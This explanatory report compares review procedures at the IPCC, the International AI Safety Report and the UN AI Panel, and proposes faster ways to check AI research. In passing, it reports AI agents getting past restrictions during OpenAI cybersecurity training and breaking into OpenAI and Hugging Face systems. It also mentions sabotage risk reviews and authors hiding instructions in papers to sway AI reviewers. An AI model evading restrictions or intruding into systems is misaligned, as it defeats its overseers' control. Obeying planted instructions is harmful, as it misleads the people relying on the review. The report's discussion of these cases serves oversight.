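The IPCC's fifth assessment took six years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the main reports of the seventh assessment should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In early December they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

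*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes a dispute over when the IPCC should publish its three working group reports. One side wants all three in 2028, to inform the second global stocktake, a collective review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The other wants to spread them over 2028 and 2029, arguing that matching the stocktake would politicise the science and leave less than three years from the selection of authors. All four options under discussion in October have the first report appearing in April or May 2028, so the dispute is mainly about the other two.

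The two full rounds of review take about four months together, plus the time authors need to respond. Review is therefore not the main cause of the delay, and a body with a shorter cycle could keep something like these two rounds. The reports are also more current than the length of a cycle suggests. For the sixth assessment, authors could cite papers that journals had accepted by a cutoff one to three months before the final draft.

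Review comments on IPCC assessments rose from about 90,000 on the fourth to more than 140,000 on the fifth and over 206,000 on the sixth. The InterAcademy Council thought that even 90,000 stretched the authors' ability to answer thoughtfully. In a paper for the IPCC's March meeting, the IPCC (2026) secretariat listed growing comment volumes and inconsistent numbers of review editors among the problems that needed attention. One of the IPCC's leaders suggested review editors could organise group reviews on particular topics. Several others wanted urgent guidance on the use of AI in the IPCC's work.

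Assessment bodies still have good reason to answer every comment. The InterAcademy Council could establish how the glacier claim got through review only because the IPCC had kept each comment and reply. If authors answered only the comments that someone else judged important, the record would be shorter, and a neglected warning might be harder to find.

Line-by-line approval drew more complaints from the Council's respondents than any other stage. Many feared that governments would reinterpret findings for political reasons. Approval meetings last several days and often end with an all-night session, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. An author who works for a government may have to contradict it while sitting beside its delegates. According to the March 2026 paper, the rules also contain no plan in case governments fail to agree on a summary.

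The economist Tol (2022) gives examples of political pressure in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*. A late draft of the fifth assessment's summary, Tol writes, explained clearly why research had long predicted that talks on binding emission targets would fail, but the passage was removed at the meeting with governments. In the 1990s, poorer countries, India in particular, objected to a chapter whose method of valuing health risks made richer people appear to be worth more, and the chapter was then disowned in the summary.

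Defenders of the procedure reply that governments' opposing interests may cancel out, and that authors can and do reject changes that conflict with the underlying report. Approval also gives governments a stake in the conclusions. The glacier case offers some support for involving governments, since a government's comment got the claim removed from the summary. But that comment came during written review, so it isn't evidence that having delegates negotiate sentences improves accuracy. The InterAcademy Council suggested that governments approve summaries section by section, as they already do for the longer text of the synthesis report, and focus on the main messages.

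Tol complains more broadly that the IPCC finds it hard to judge its own past claims or the past policies of the governments that oversee it. For example, Tol writes that when two statisticians criticised how the IPCC's scenarios of future emissions compared incomes between countries, people close to the IPCC first ridiculed them and only later conceded part of the point. Tol also accepts that the original criticism was overstated, and calls the forecast that the IPCC will fail to assess past policy "necessarily speculative". The paper's four cases were chosen to support its argument, and several concern the neglect of economics, Tol's own field.

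To its credit, the IPCC joined the UN in requesting the 2010 review, published the findings and adopted many of the recommendations. Harold Shapiro, the economist who chaired the review, said the organisation had adapted before, but that its management had become less agile than it needed to be. The error protocol also helps, but it covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, not new evidence or new interpretations. The IPCC could use it to correct the glacier date, but not to check whether a forecast that was reasonable in 2007 turned out to be wrong.

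Tol proposes that national authorities for research and higher education take control of the IPCC from the officials who now oversee it. That might make it easier to criticise past climate policy. It would do less to encourage self-criticism among the experts, because those who build the scenarios and those who assess them would still come largely from the same group.

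## How are the current international AI assessments reviewed?

The two international assessments of AI take much less time than the IPCC's, and their drafts receive lighter review. The International AI Safety Report goes to a long list of outside readers before publication. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) released its first report in July 2026 without naming any outside reviewers. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

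### The Chair's last word

The British government set out the Safety Report's procedure in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Chair decides what the report covers, appoints the writers and the senior experts who advise them, and has final authority over the text. A secretariat handles recruitment, collects comments and coordinates the edits.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The UN and the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park nominated its members. The advisory panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on the drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to get its members to agree on the content. If the members can't agree, the Chair decides and shows the advisory panel a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

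A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but, unlike a delegate at an IPCC approval meeting, cannot delay the approval of a sentence. The Safety Report avoids the negotiations that slow the IPCC down, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement. The procedure has no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors, and it doesn't require the writers to answer comments in writing or anyone to publish them. Only members of the advisory panel can record a dissent, not writers or outside reviewers.

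These rules covered the first report, and the government intended to update them before any later one. In a later edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the division of power a little differently. The writers, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the Chair kept "ultimate responsibility". It isn't clear who would prevail if the Chair and most of the writers disagreed.

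### Who read the 2026 edition

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups. The writers and the Chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

The advisory panel for this edition had nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. China nominated a member, but the United States is not listed, even though American companies make many of the systems the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues also list 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. About 70 other people commented informally.

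The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff can correct mistakes that outsiders would miss, such as a confusion between two versions of a model. They also have a reason to want milder wording about their own products. Without seeing their comments, a reader can't tell whether a company corrected a date or objected to a finding, or how the writers responded. Anyone trying to trace an error like the IPCC's glacier claim would probably need the secretariat's files.

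### Good enough to cite

The 2024 procedure allows sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field changes quickly, but the writers must cite only "high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The procedure does not define quality, but the report's interim edition, published in May 2024, listed some signs of it. A good source makes an original contribution, represents earlier research accurately, discusses objections in good faith, explains its choice of methods, acknowledges their limits, and has influenced other scientists.

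Writers can judge most of these signs by reading the source, as conference reviewers do. A company's preprint on biological weapons that describes its test clearly, lists some weaknesses and attracts many citations would do well on this list even if a bug in the scoring program had produced the result. The list does not cover whether anyone else has obtained the same result or who paid for the work. Influence is also a doubtful guide, because a new finding has had no time to gain any and a famous company's paper will attract attention whatever its merits. The list also applies to one source at a time, whereas GRADE rates all the studies on a question together.

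### Forty authors, no named reviewers

The General Assembly left the UN Panel to write its own procedures. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on how to operate, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

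The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all member governments adopts the rules. In a June 2026 article, published shortly before the Panel's first report, Oweke warned that the Panel's scientific credibility would depend on rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had little time to develop review procedures. It first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* describes, in its closing pages, a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript.

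The Panel also lists three staff members of the United Nations University, who supported the editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on matters of substance, and nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. It names no outside reviewers and describes no round of outside comments. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that this consultation had not yet taken place. Members may still have shown passages to colleagues, since the Panel is allowed to consult outsiders informally.

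Governments did not approve the report either. The Panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and the UN says in its FAQ that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Panel thus avoided political bargaining over the wording, but it also did not get written comments from governments, which had proved useful in the glacier case.

In a press statement, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities described in the report "independently verified". This is true in that the Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and examined other people's research, but nothing in the Panel's account suggests that anyone independent of the Panel verified its text.

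The report shows a few signs of haste. One paper on machine translation in health care appears in the reference list under three numbers, and the 2026 Safety Report appears under two. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, but they presumably meant "unanimous". These errors are harmless, but a fresh reader would probably have caught them and might have caught something more serious.

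When the UN Panel's assessment agrees with the Safety Report, governments should not treat the agreement as independent confirmation. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must act before the evidence is in. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

### Consensus and company data

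A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the Panel's methods. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the Panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document scientific disagreement. They also could not tell why the Panel had given advanced AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the harms of existing systems. They pointed out that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the most prominent members, though they did not doubt the members' integrity.

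Ressa had defended the method at the launch, saying that a group of 40 scientists who have to agree does not drift toward the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. Ressa called the result "the minimum we all agree on". Requiring agreement gives readers some protection against exaggeration, but a few members could also block a well-supported finding without readers ever knowing. Ressa's description is also hard to reconcile with the Panel's disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point.

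The report records uncertainty in the research. In a section on gaps in the evidence, the Panel notes that forecasts of AI's effect on economic productivity differ because economists make different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI. But the Panel does not say where its own members disagreed, or which side had the better evidence.

The Umeå researchers' other main complaint was that the Panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", even though the Panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. The researchers' examples were scores on standard tests and an estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling.

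The doubling estimate is a weak example of the complaint. It comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and the Panel's references include a peer-reviewed version published in the NeurIPS proceedings. The test scores are a better example. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the Panel cites a leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. It also cites Anthropic's technical report on one of Anthropic's own models.

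Company documents are the natural source for some facts, such as what a company has promised to do before releasing a model, but they are weaker evidence of how safe or capable the model is. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to explain how it corrects for the fact that companies wrote these documents, not to exclude them. That request is reasonable, even if some of their examples are not.

They proposed that the Panel publish its method for assessing evidence, choosing topics and handling minority views. They also proposed that it use calibrated language and release summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. Other proposals concerned the Panel's funding and its members' interests.

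### An "advance unedited version"

The Panel's next publication, released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York, was a brief on a recent incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) got past restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

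*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. Without evidence from the developers, the Panel could hardly have written about the incident, because companies hold most of the records of what happens inside their systems. METR's investigation gave the Panel an outside account to compare with the companies' own.

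The Panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", which in UN usage means that the UN's editors have not finished with the text. The label does not indicate whether other scientists have reviewed it. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), mentions no outside reviewers and repeats that the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. Oweke had expected thematic briefs to receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution does not require outside review of either, so any difference must come from the Panel's own practice.

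The Panel promises to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, which would let readers see what had changed. This is simpler than the IPCC's protocol for correcting errors, but a minister who read the brief in September may never see the revision.

The Panel says that its brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but the press release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident can show that particular safeguards failed, but a claim about the whole model of safeguarding needs broader evidence. An outside reviewer of the draft could have asked for that evidence or for a narrower claim.

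In October, three of the Umeå researchers published a second critique, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They asked why the Panel had picked this incident over others, and argued that the choice made an ordinary failure of security and corporate oversight look like a new technical problem. The Panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet, so it seems to have chosen the case because it illustrates a risk. Such a case can show that something is possible, but not how common it is.

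The Panel and its critics disagree less about the causes than the critique's title suggests. In its press release, the Panel says the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It adds a graver concern, that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. The critics accept the first explanation but reject the second.

Much of that dispute is about how to read the text that AI agents produce while they work. The Panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues found passages that go further, including one in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit other agents. They argue that the agents' text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, and so cannot reveal a motive.

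Computer logs can establish that an agent got past a restriction, regardless of what it wrote at the time. Explaining why it did so requires other evidence, such as experiments that test whether its written reasons predict what it does next. The critics' argument does not settle why the agent acted either, because text shaped by training data could still be a useful guide to behaviour. A reviewer from outside the Panel could have asked the authors to separate what the logs show from what they inferred from the agents' words.

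The Panel's website lists this as its only thematic brief so far. The Panel has said that later briefs may cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of different ways of governing AI.

### The assessments side by side

The IPIE peer-reviews its own reports internally. This can improve a report, but the same organisation is responsible for both writing and checking it. The IPCC has a similar weakness in how it picks review editors, but open registration and published comments partly make up for it.

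The two AI assessments differ most in who sees a draft. Compared with the IPCC, both make little of their review public.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews drafts? | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | No outside reviewers named for the July report | Any expert who registers, and governments |
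| Must it publish comments? | No, though it names reviewers | No | Yes, with the authors' replies |
| Which evidence is allowed? | "High-quality" sources, with or without peer review | Existing research; the July report also cites company documents and news reports | Priority for peer-reviewed work, with other sources allowed |
| Who decides on the text? | The Chair, under the 2024 rules | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Lead authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary |
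| How does dissent appear? | Advisory panel members may add a footnote or appendix | A general note that members need not endorse every point | An annex describes significant scientific disagreement that remains |

The UN Panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If the Panel had a draft ready by January or February, it could fit in one review round as long as the IPCC's and respond to the comments, but it probably couldn't fit in two rounds.

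## How could a body get important AI research reviewed in time?

An assessment body that accepts only peer-reviewed research misses the newest evidence on AI, much of which companies own. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes this dilemma, following a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. Other researchers add to the problem by publishing important work without peer review so that it has an effect sooner.

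Pouget and colleagues recommended two assessments. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI every year. Each report would then have a suitable pace, but the independent scientists would have to vet their sources rigorously, since competition and legal worries could affect what companies choose to share.

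An assessment body can arrange its own checks on the papers that matter most, rather than wait for a journal or conference to review them. The right check depends on the kind of mistake the body wants to catch.

### Paying experts to read chosen papers

A body can pick an important paper, recruit specialists and pay them to review it by a deadline. Unlike conference reviewers, these specialists can spend all their time checking whether the paper is right. They are likely to catch problems that careful reading can reveal, such as an unfair comparison, a missing detail or a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

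The Unjournal (2026) already commissions and publishes reviews of research that could inform major public decisions, mostly in economics and social science but also in AI governance. Its evaluators spend a median of eight hours on a paper, with a range of three to 32, according to its own survey. They receive $200 to $400, including a $100 bonus for promptness (The Unjournal, *For prospective evaluators*). The Unjournal estimates that evaluating one more paper costs about $1,700.

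A reviewer may spend eight hours reading a paper and still miss a bug in its scoring program. A body that commissions reviews should therefore ask for the data and code and have at least one reviewer examine them.

### Inviting comments after publication

Open review is easier to arrange, because anyone can comment on a public preprint at any time. It may attract a specialist no editor would have thought to ask, but usually nobody comments. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* cites a study of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, which found that fewer than 10% of preprints had received any comments. A third of the comments came from the preprints' own authors. An assessor therefore can't treat a lack of comments as approval.

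Peer Community In, a network of researchers who review preprints, gives each preprint an editor, who finds reviewers and publishes their reports. It estimates the full cost at €1,138 for an article that also appears in its journal, or €439 if donated work is not counted. An AI body could combine open comment with invited review by keeping a public comment page for each major source and asking a few named people to start the discussion.

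### Reviewing the plan before the results

In a registered report, reviewers examine the question and the method before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. In a second, shorter review, reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan. The neuroscience journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013.

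With registered reports, reviewers can object to a bad method while there is still time to change it, and authors can't quietly drop an analysis that turned out badly. The psychologist Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary publishing hides many failures.

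A company that plans to test whether its next model gives dangerous help with biology could submit its questions, prompts, scoring program and threshold for concern to reviewers several months ahead. A reviewer might ask for several wordings of each question. The company could then use the approved plan for several models in a row, so the review would delay only the first test. This approach cannot help with unexpected incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026, because nobody plans studies of them beforehand.

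### Repeating the study

Replication can find errors that reading can't, but which errors it finds depends on what the second team repeats. If the team reruns the original code on the original data, it can check whether the code produces the published numbers, but a bug in the scoring program would produce the same wrong score again. A team that writes its own program from the paper's description has a good chance of exposing the bug. If it also writes new test questions, it can test whether the result depended on the original ones.

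The best-known precedent comes from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration reported in 2015 on its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the replications. When a replication fails, an assessor should lower the confidence of any conclusion that rests on the original study. The failure doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second team can also make mistakes or work under different conditions.

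Some AI studies take far more time and resources to replicate than others. Repeating a test on a model that anyone can download may take days, while a trial with human novices could take months. Only a few companies could repeat the training of a leading model. Companies also update and withdraw their models, so anyone replicating a study may need the company to keep the tested version available.

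AI agents may reduce some of the work that review requires. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and human checkers agreed on 86%. A third check resolved the disagreements and found that both the agent and the human checkers had made errors.

### Reading what a company won't publish

Some evidence will stay secret because it could help an attacker or has commercial value. Outsiders can still review it under an agreement with the company that holds it. The non-profit METR has done so several times with Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe.

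In the 2025 pilot, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For an early 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would engage in sabotage, the reviewers saw five passages omitted from the public version. They also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published a review of each version and explained the differences.

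In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier reviews had allowed.

A confidential reviewer can notice that a company left an awkward result out of the public version, or that the company's own staff had doubts, but will find it much harder to notice a document the company never handed over. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it was also judging the company's argument, which is easier than working out independently how dangerous a model is. Readers have to trust a judgement about evidence they can't see, as they did with the manufacturers' studies of glyphosate.

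METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, and an international body should do the same. Before a review starts, the body's agreement with the company should specify which records the reviewers will see, who decides on redactions and whether the company can delay publication. If the company refuses a request, the body should be free to say so. If a company rejects these terms, the body could give that company's claims less weight in its assessment report.

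### What would it cost?

Suppose an assessment report cites 1,000 sources and its main conclusions depend on 50 of them. Suppose also that each paper needs three reviewers, who each spend a day and a half on it, and that repeating a study takes 20 days of work.

| Task | Calculation | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 sources | 1,000 × 3 × 1.5 | 4,500 |
| Review the 50 most important | 50 × 3 × 1.5 | 225 |
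| Replicate ten of the 50 | 10 × 20 | 200 |

Reviewing everything would take about 20 working years. Reviewing the 50 papers and replicating ten would take 425 person-days, or just under two working years. People could do most of this work in parallel, so the body could finish within a few months if it recruited 150 reviewers promptly or asked some people to review several papers.

Assuming a day and a half per review seems reasonable. If each review took eight hours, The Unjournal's median, the 50 papers would take 150 person-days. If each took 32 hours, the longest time recorded there, they would take 600. At The Unjournal's price of $1,700 a paper, the reviews would cost $85,000, though that price may not cover three reviewers. Replication time is harder to predict, and a single trial with human participants could use up all 200 days.

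### Which fifty?

The body should start from its conclusions and identify, for each one, the sources it could not remove without changing the wording or the stated confidence. Among those, it would give priority to surprising results, claims by a company about its own product, and papers that nobody had reviewed. If reviewers had already examined a paper in depth elsewhere and their reviews were public, the body could review a newer paper instead.

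This method would miss some problems. If twenty studies all use the same flawed test, the authors could remove any one of them without weakening the conclusion, so none would make the list. The authors should therefore also list the tests and datasets that many sources share, and have experts review those directly. A review of cited papers also can't reveal a study that the authors overlooked. And a claim that looks minor during drafting may become famous later. The method would probably have missed the IPCC's date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, which appeared in a regional chapter and was not a main finding.

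Checking a random sample of the other 950 sources would give some protection. Reviewing 30 of them in the same way would add 135 person-days. If a tenth of the 950 had serious faults that reviewers could detect, the chance of finding none in a sample of 30 would be only about 4%. Finding none would be fairly good evidence that fewer than a tenth had such faults, though a few could still remain.

Authors may also prefer to submit their safest sources for review. Someone other than the authors should be able to add papers to the list, and the body should publish it so that outsiders can see what is missing.

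### What happened when medicine hurried

During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors and governments needed results within weeks. Serge Horbach studied 14 medical journals early in the pandemic and found that the average time from submission to publication fell by 49% for papers on the coronavirus. The largest reduction was in the time spent on peer review.

One of the worst errors appeared in The Lancet, a leading journal, which published a study in May 2020 linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among COVID-19 patients. A small company called Surgisphere supplied the data, which it said came from the hospital records of about 96,000 people. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Other scientists soon noticed implausible figures, and Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data. Three of the four authors retracted the paper 13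 days after it appeared. The peer reviewers had not seen the underlying records, and access to them would probably have helped more than extra time to read the paper.

Most preprints of clinical trials held up much better. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* examined 152 preprints from 2021, of which 119 later appeared in journals. In 65 of these (55%), the journal version differed from the preprint in its outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but the main conclusion changed in only two. For research on the 2022 mpox emergency, *An evaluation of the preprints* similarly found that most changes in the numbers left the main conclusions intact, although three changes reversed a study's conclusion.

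These comparisons omit preprints that no journal published, which may include the worst ones. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* acknowledges this gap but found that the unpublished trials generally resembled the published ones. Agreement between a preprint and its journal version doesn't prove that both are right, because peer reviewers may have missed errors in the preprint. In the mpox study, both versions were generally of low quality.

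Randomised trials are also an unusually favourable case, because researchers normally register a trial's plan in advance and measure familiar outcomes, such as deaths. AI evaluations have no comparable routine, so a body shouldn't assume that only two in 119 AI preprints would need a new conclusion.

Medicine also has living reviews, which a team updates as new studies appear. One of them, COVID-NMA, collected trials of COVID-19 treatments and included preprints. Readers of a living review don't have to wait months for the next edition, and the team can correct an early result when a better one arrives. But a living review can also spread a bad preprint quickly, and the team has to keep checking old entries for retractions and revised versions. An AI body could keep a public table of the evidence for each main conclusion and update it between annual reports. This would work better for fast-moving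 subjects, such as what current models can do, than for slow ones.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can review papers much faster than people. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, organisers gave every paper one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than $1 each.

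Researchers measure the accuracy of such systems by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the systems find. Biswas and colleagues did this with papers from the previous year's conference. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight subject areas, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in recent preprints. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) added one serious flaw to each of 200 articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

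| Study | Papers | Errors found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 64% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | 72% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% |
| Hamroun | General science and medicine | 61% |

Human reviewers often do worse on such tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial at a medical journal in which 221 reviewers found, on average, two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. The papers and errors differed from those in the AI studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

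Scores vary widely between models. In Hamroun's study, the weakest of four models found only 17.0% of the flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction, and the models found between 12% and 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers. Longer instructions greatly helped the weaker models. A body would therefore need to test the exact model and instructions it planned to use, and retest them after each change.

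Combining systems catches more errors. Six models together found 83.3% of the errors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and all of Litvak's systems together found 93 of 100. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure, and no system flagged the omission. This weakness matters for evidence from developers, because a company can mislead an assessor by leaving out an unfavourable test.

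AI reviewers also exaggerate problems. Hamroun's four models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of articles that top journals had already published. Some of those articles may have deserved it, but the rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, so the models account for much of the disagreement with the journals. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) examined reviews of 48 papers on AI safety and alignment. For accepted papers, most of the AI systems treated 25% to 55% of their criticisms as grounds for rejection, while the conferences had treated none of the human reviewers' criticisms that way.

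### Better than human experts?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI reviewers. It compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, mostly of the same high quality that authors and editors had praised. The AI reviews scored better on every measure and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in one check GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs and mostly agreed.

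Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one may favour another's work. King and Worthington had anticipated this objection by using a judge from a different company and rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Li's other objection, that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can't judge the depth of its reviews, is harder to answer. Li also points out that no study has tested how AI reviews affect an ordinary review process, in which authors must answer every comment.

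Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, come closer to meeting Li's second objection. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields, which took 469 hours. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Two AI reviewers of the same paper raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so replacing a human panel with several AI systems would narrow the range of views.

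An assessment body has good reason to use AI reviewers alongside people. In the invented example, an AI system could read all 1,000 sources for less than $1,000, including the 950 that no human reviewer would see. Paying people to check its comments would cost far more. The most successful system in Litvak's test produced about 51 comments per paper, which would mean more than 48,000 comments on the 950 papers. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 500 working days. The body could reduce this work by having the system check only the claims that the report uses.

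Authors can manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions to it in a paper's text. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites tests in which one misleading document changed the conclusions of AI research agents about half the time. Human reviewers should write down their own view before they read the AI's, so that a manipulated AI review doesn't mislead them.

### What a proof can settle

For mathematical claims, a machine-checked proof can sometimes give a body a firmer answer than any reviewer's opinion. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, so reviewers don't have to search hundreds of pages for a gap in the logic.

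Even when a program has verified a proof, reviewers have to check that the formal theorem means what the paper's ordinary language suggests. Suppose a paper proves that a safety filter lets through at most one dangerous answer in a million, assuming that users ask the same kinds of questions as in the test. The program can confirm the proof, but it can't check whether real attackers ask such questions.

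The same limit applies to experiments. A formal proof could rule out many bugs in a scoring program by showing that it marks every answer according to its written rules, but it could not show that a high score means the model would help a novice make a weapon. Zubeldia and colleagues likewise did not test AI reviewers on missing controls or the adequacy of experiments, because such judgements generally have no clear correct answer to score against.

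### Matching the review to the urgency

Governments sometimes need advice before anyone can finish a full review. A body could then publish early if it marked each publication to show how much checking the work had received. Four levels would probably be enough, and the body could put the same marks beside each important source in a reference list. The times here are suggestions.

| Mark | Time | What the body has done | Suitable use |
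|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 3 days | Staff have confirmed who did the work, who paid and which model they tested; an AI system has looked for errors | Warning about an incident |
| Rapidly reviewed | 2 weeks | Two outside experts have read it, and the body has published their comments | Short brief on a new development |
| Fully reviewed | 8 weeks | Three outside experts have had access to data and code, and the authors have replied | Main conclusions of an annual report |
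| Replicated | 3 months or more | An independent team has obtained the central result again | Decisions that are costly to reverse |

Under this system, the UN Panel's September brief would have stated whether any outside scientist had read it, which readers could not tell from the phrase "advance unedited version".

A company might advertise a "screened" paper as if the body had endorsed it. To make that harder, the body should also list on the mark what nobody has checked, for example "no outside expert has seen the data". If reviewers relied on confidential evidence, the body should add that to the mark and list who saw the evidence.

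The lower marks should also expire. If a screened warning had received no further review after 90 days, the body would have to review it, withdraw it or explain publicly why it could do neither. Otherwise, staff busy with the next emergency could leave a warning in place for years after only a three-day check.

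## How can a method of auditing AI be shown to work?

The most direct way to test an audit method is to try it on systems with known faults and count how many it finds, then try it on sound systems and count the false alarms. Much of the research on AI audits has not reached that stage. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 papers on audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Of these papers, 65.5% proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

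### What each kind of audit can establish

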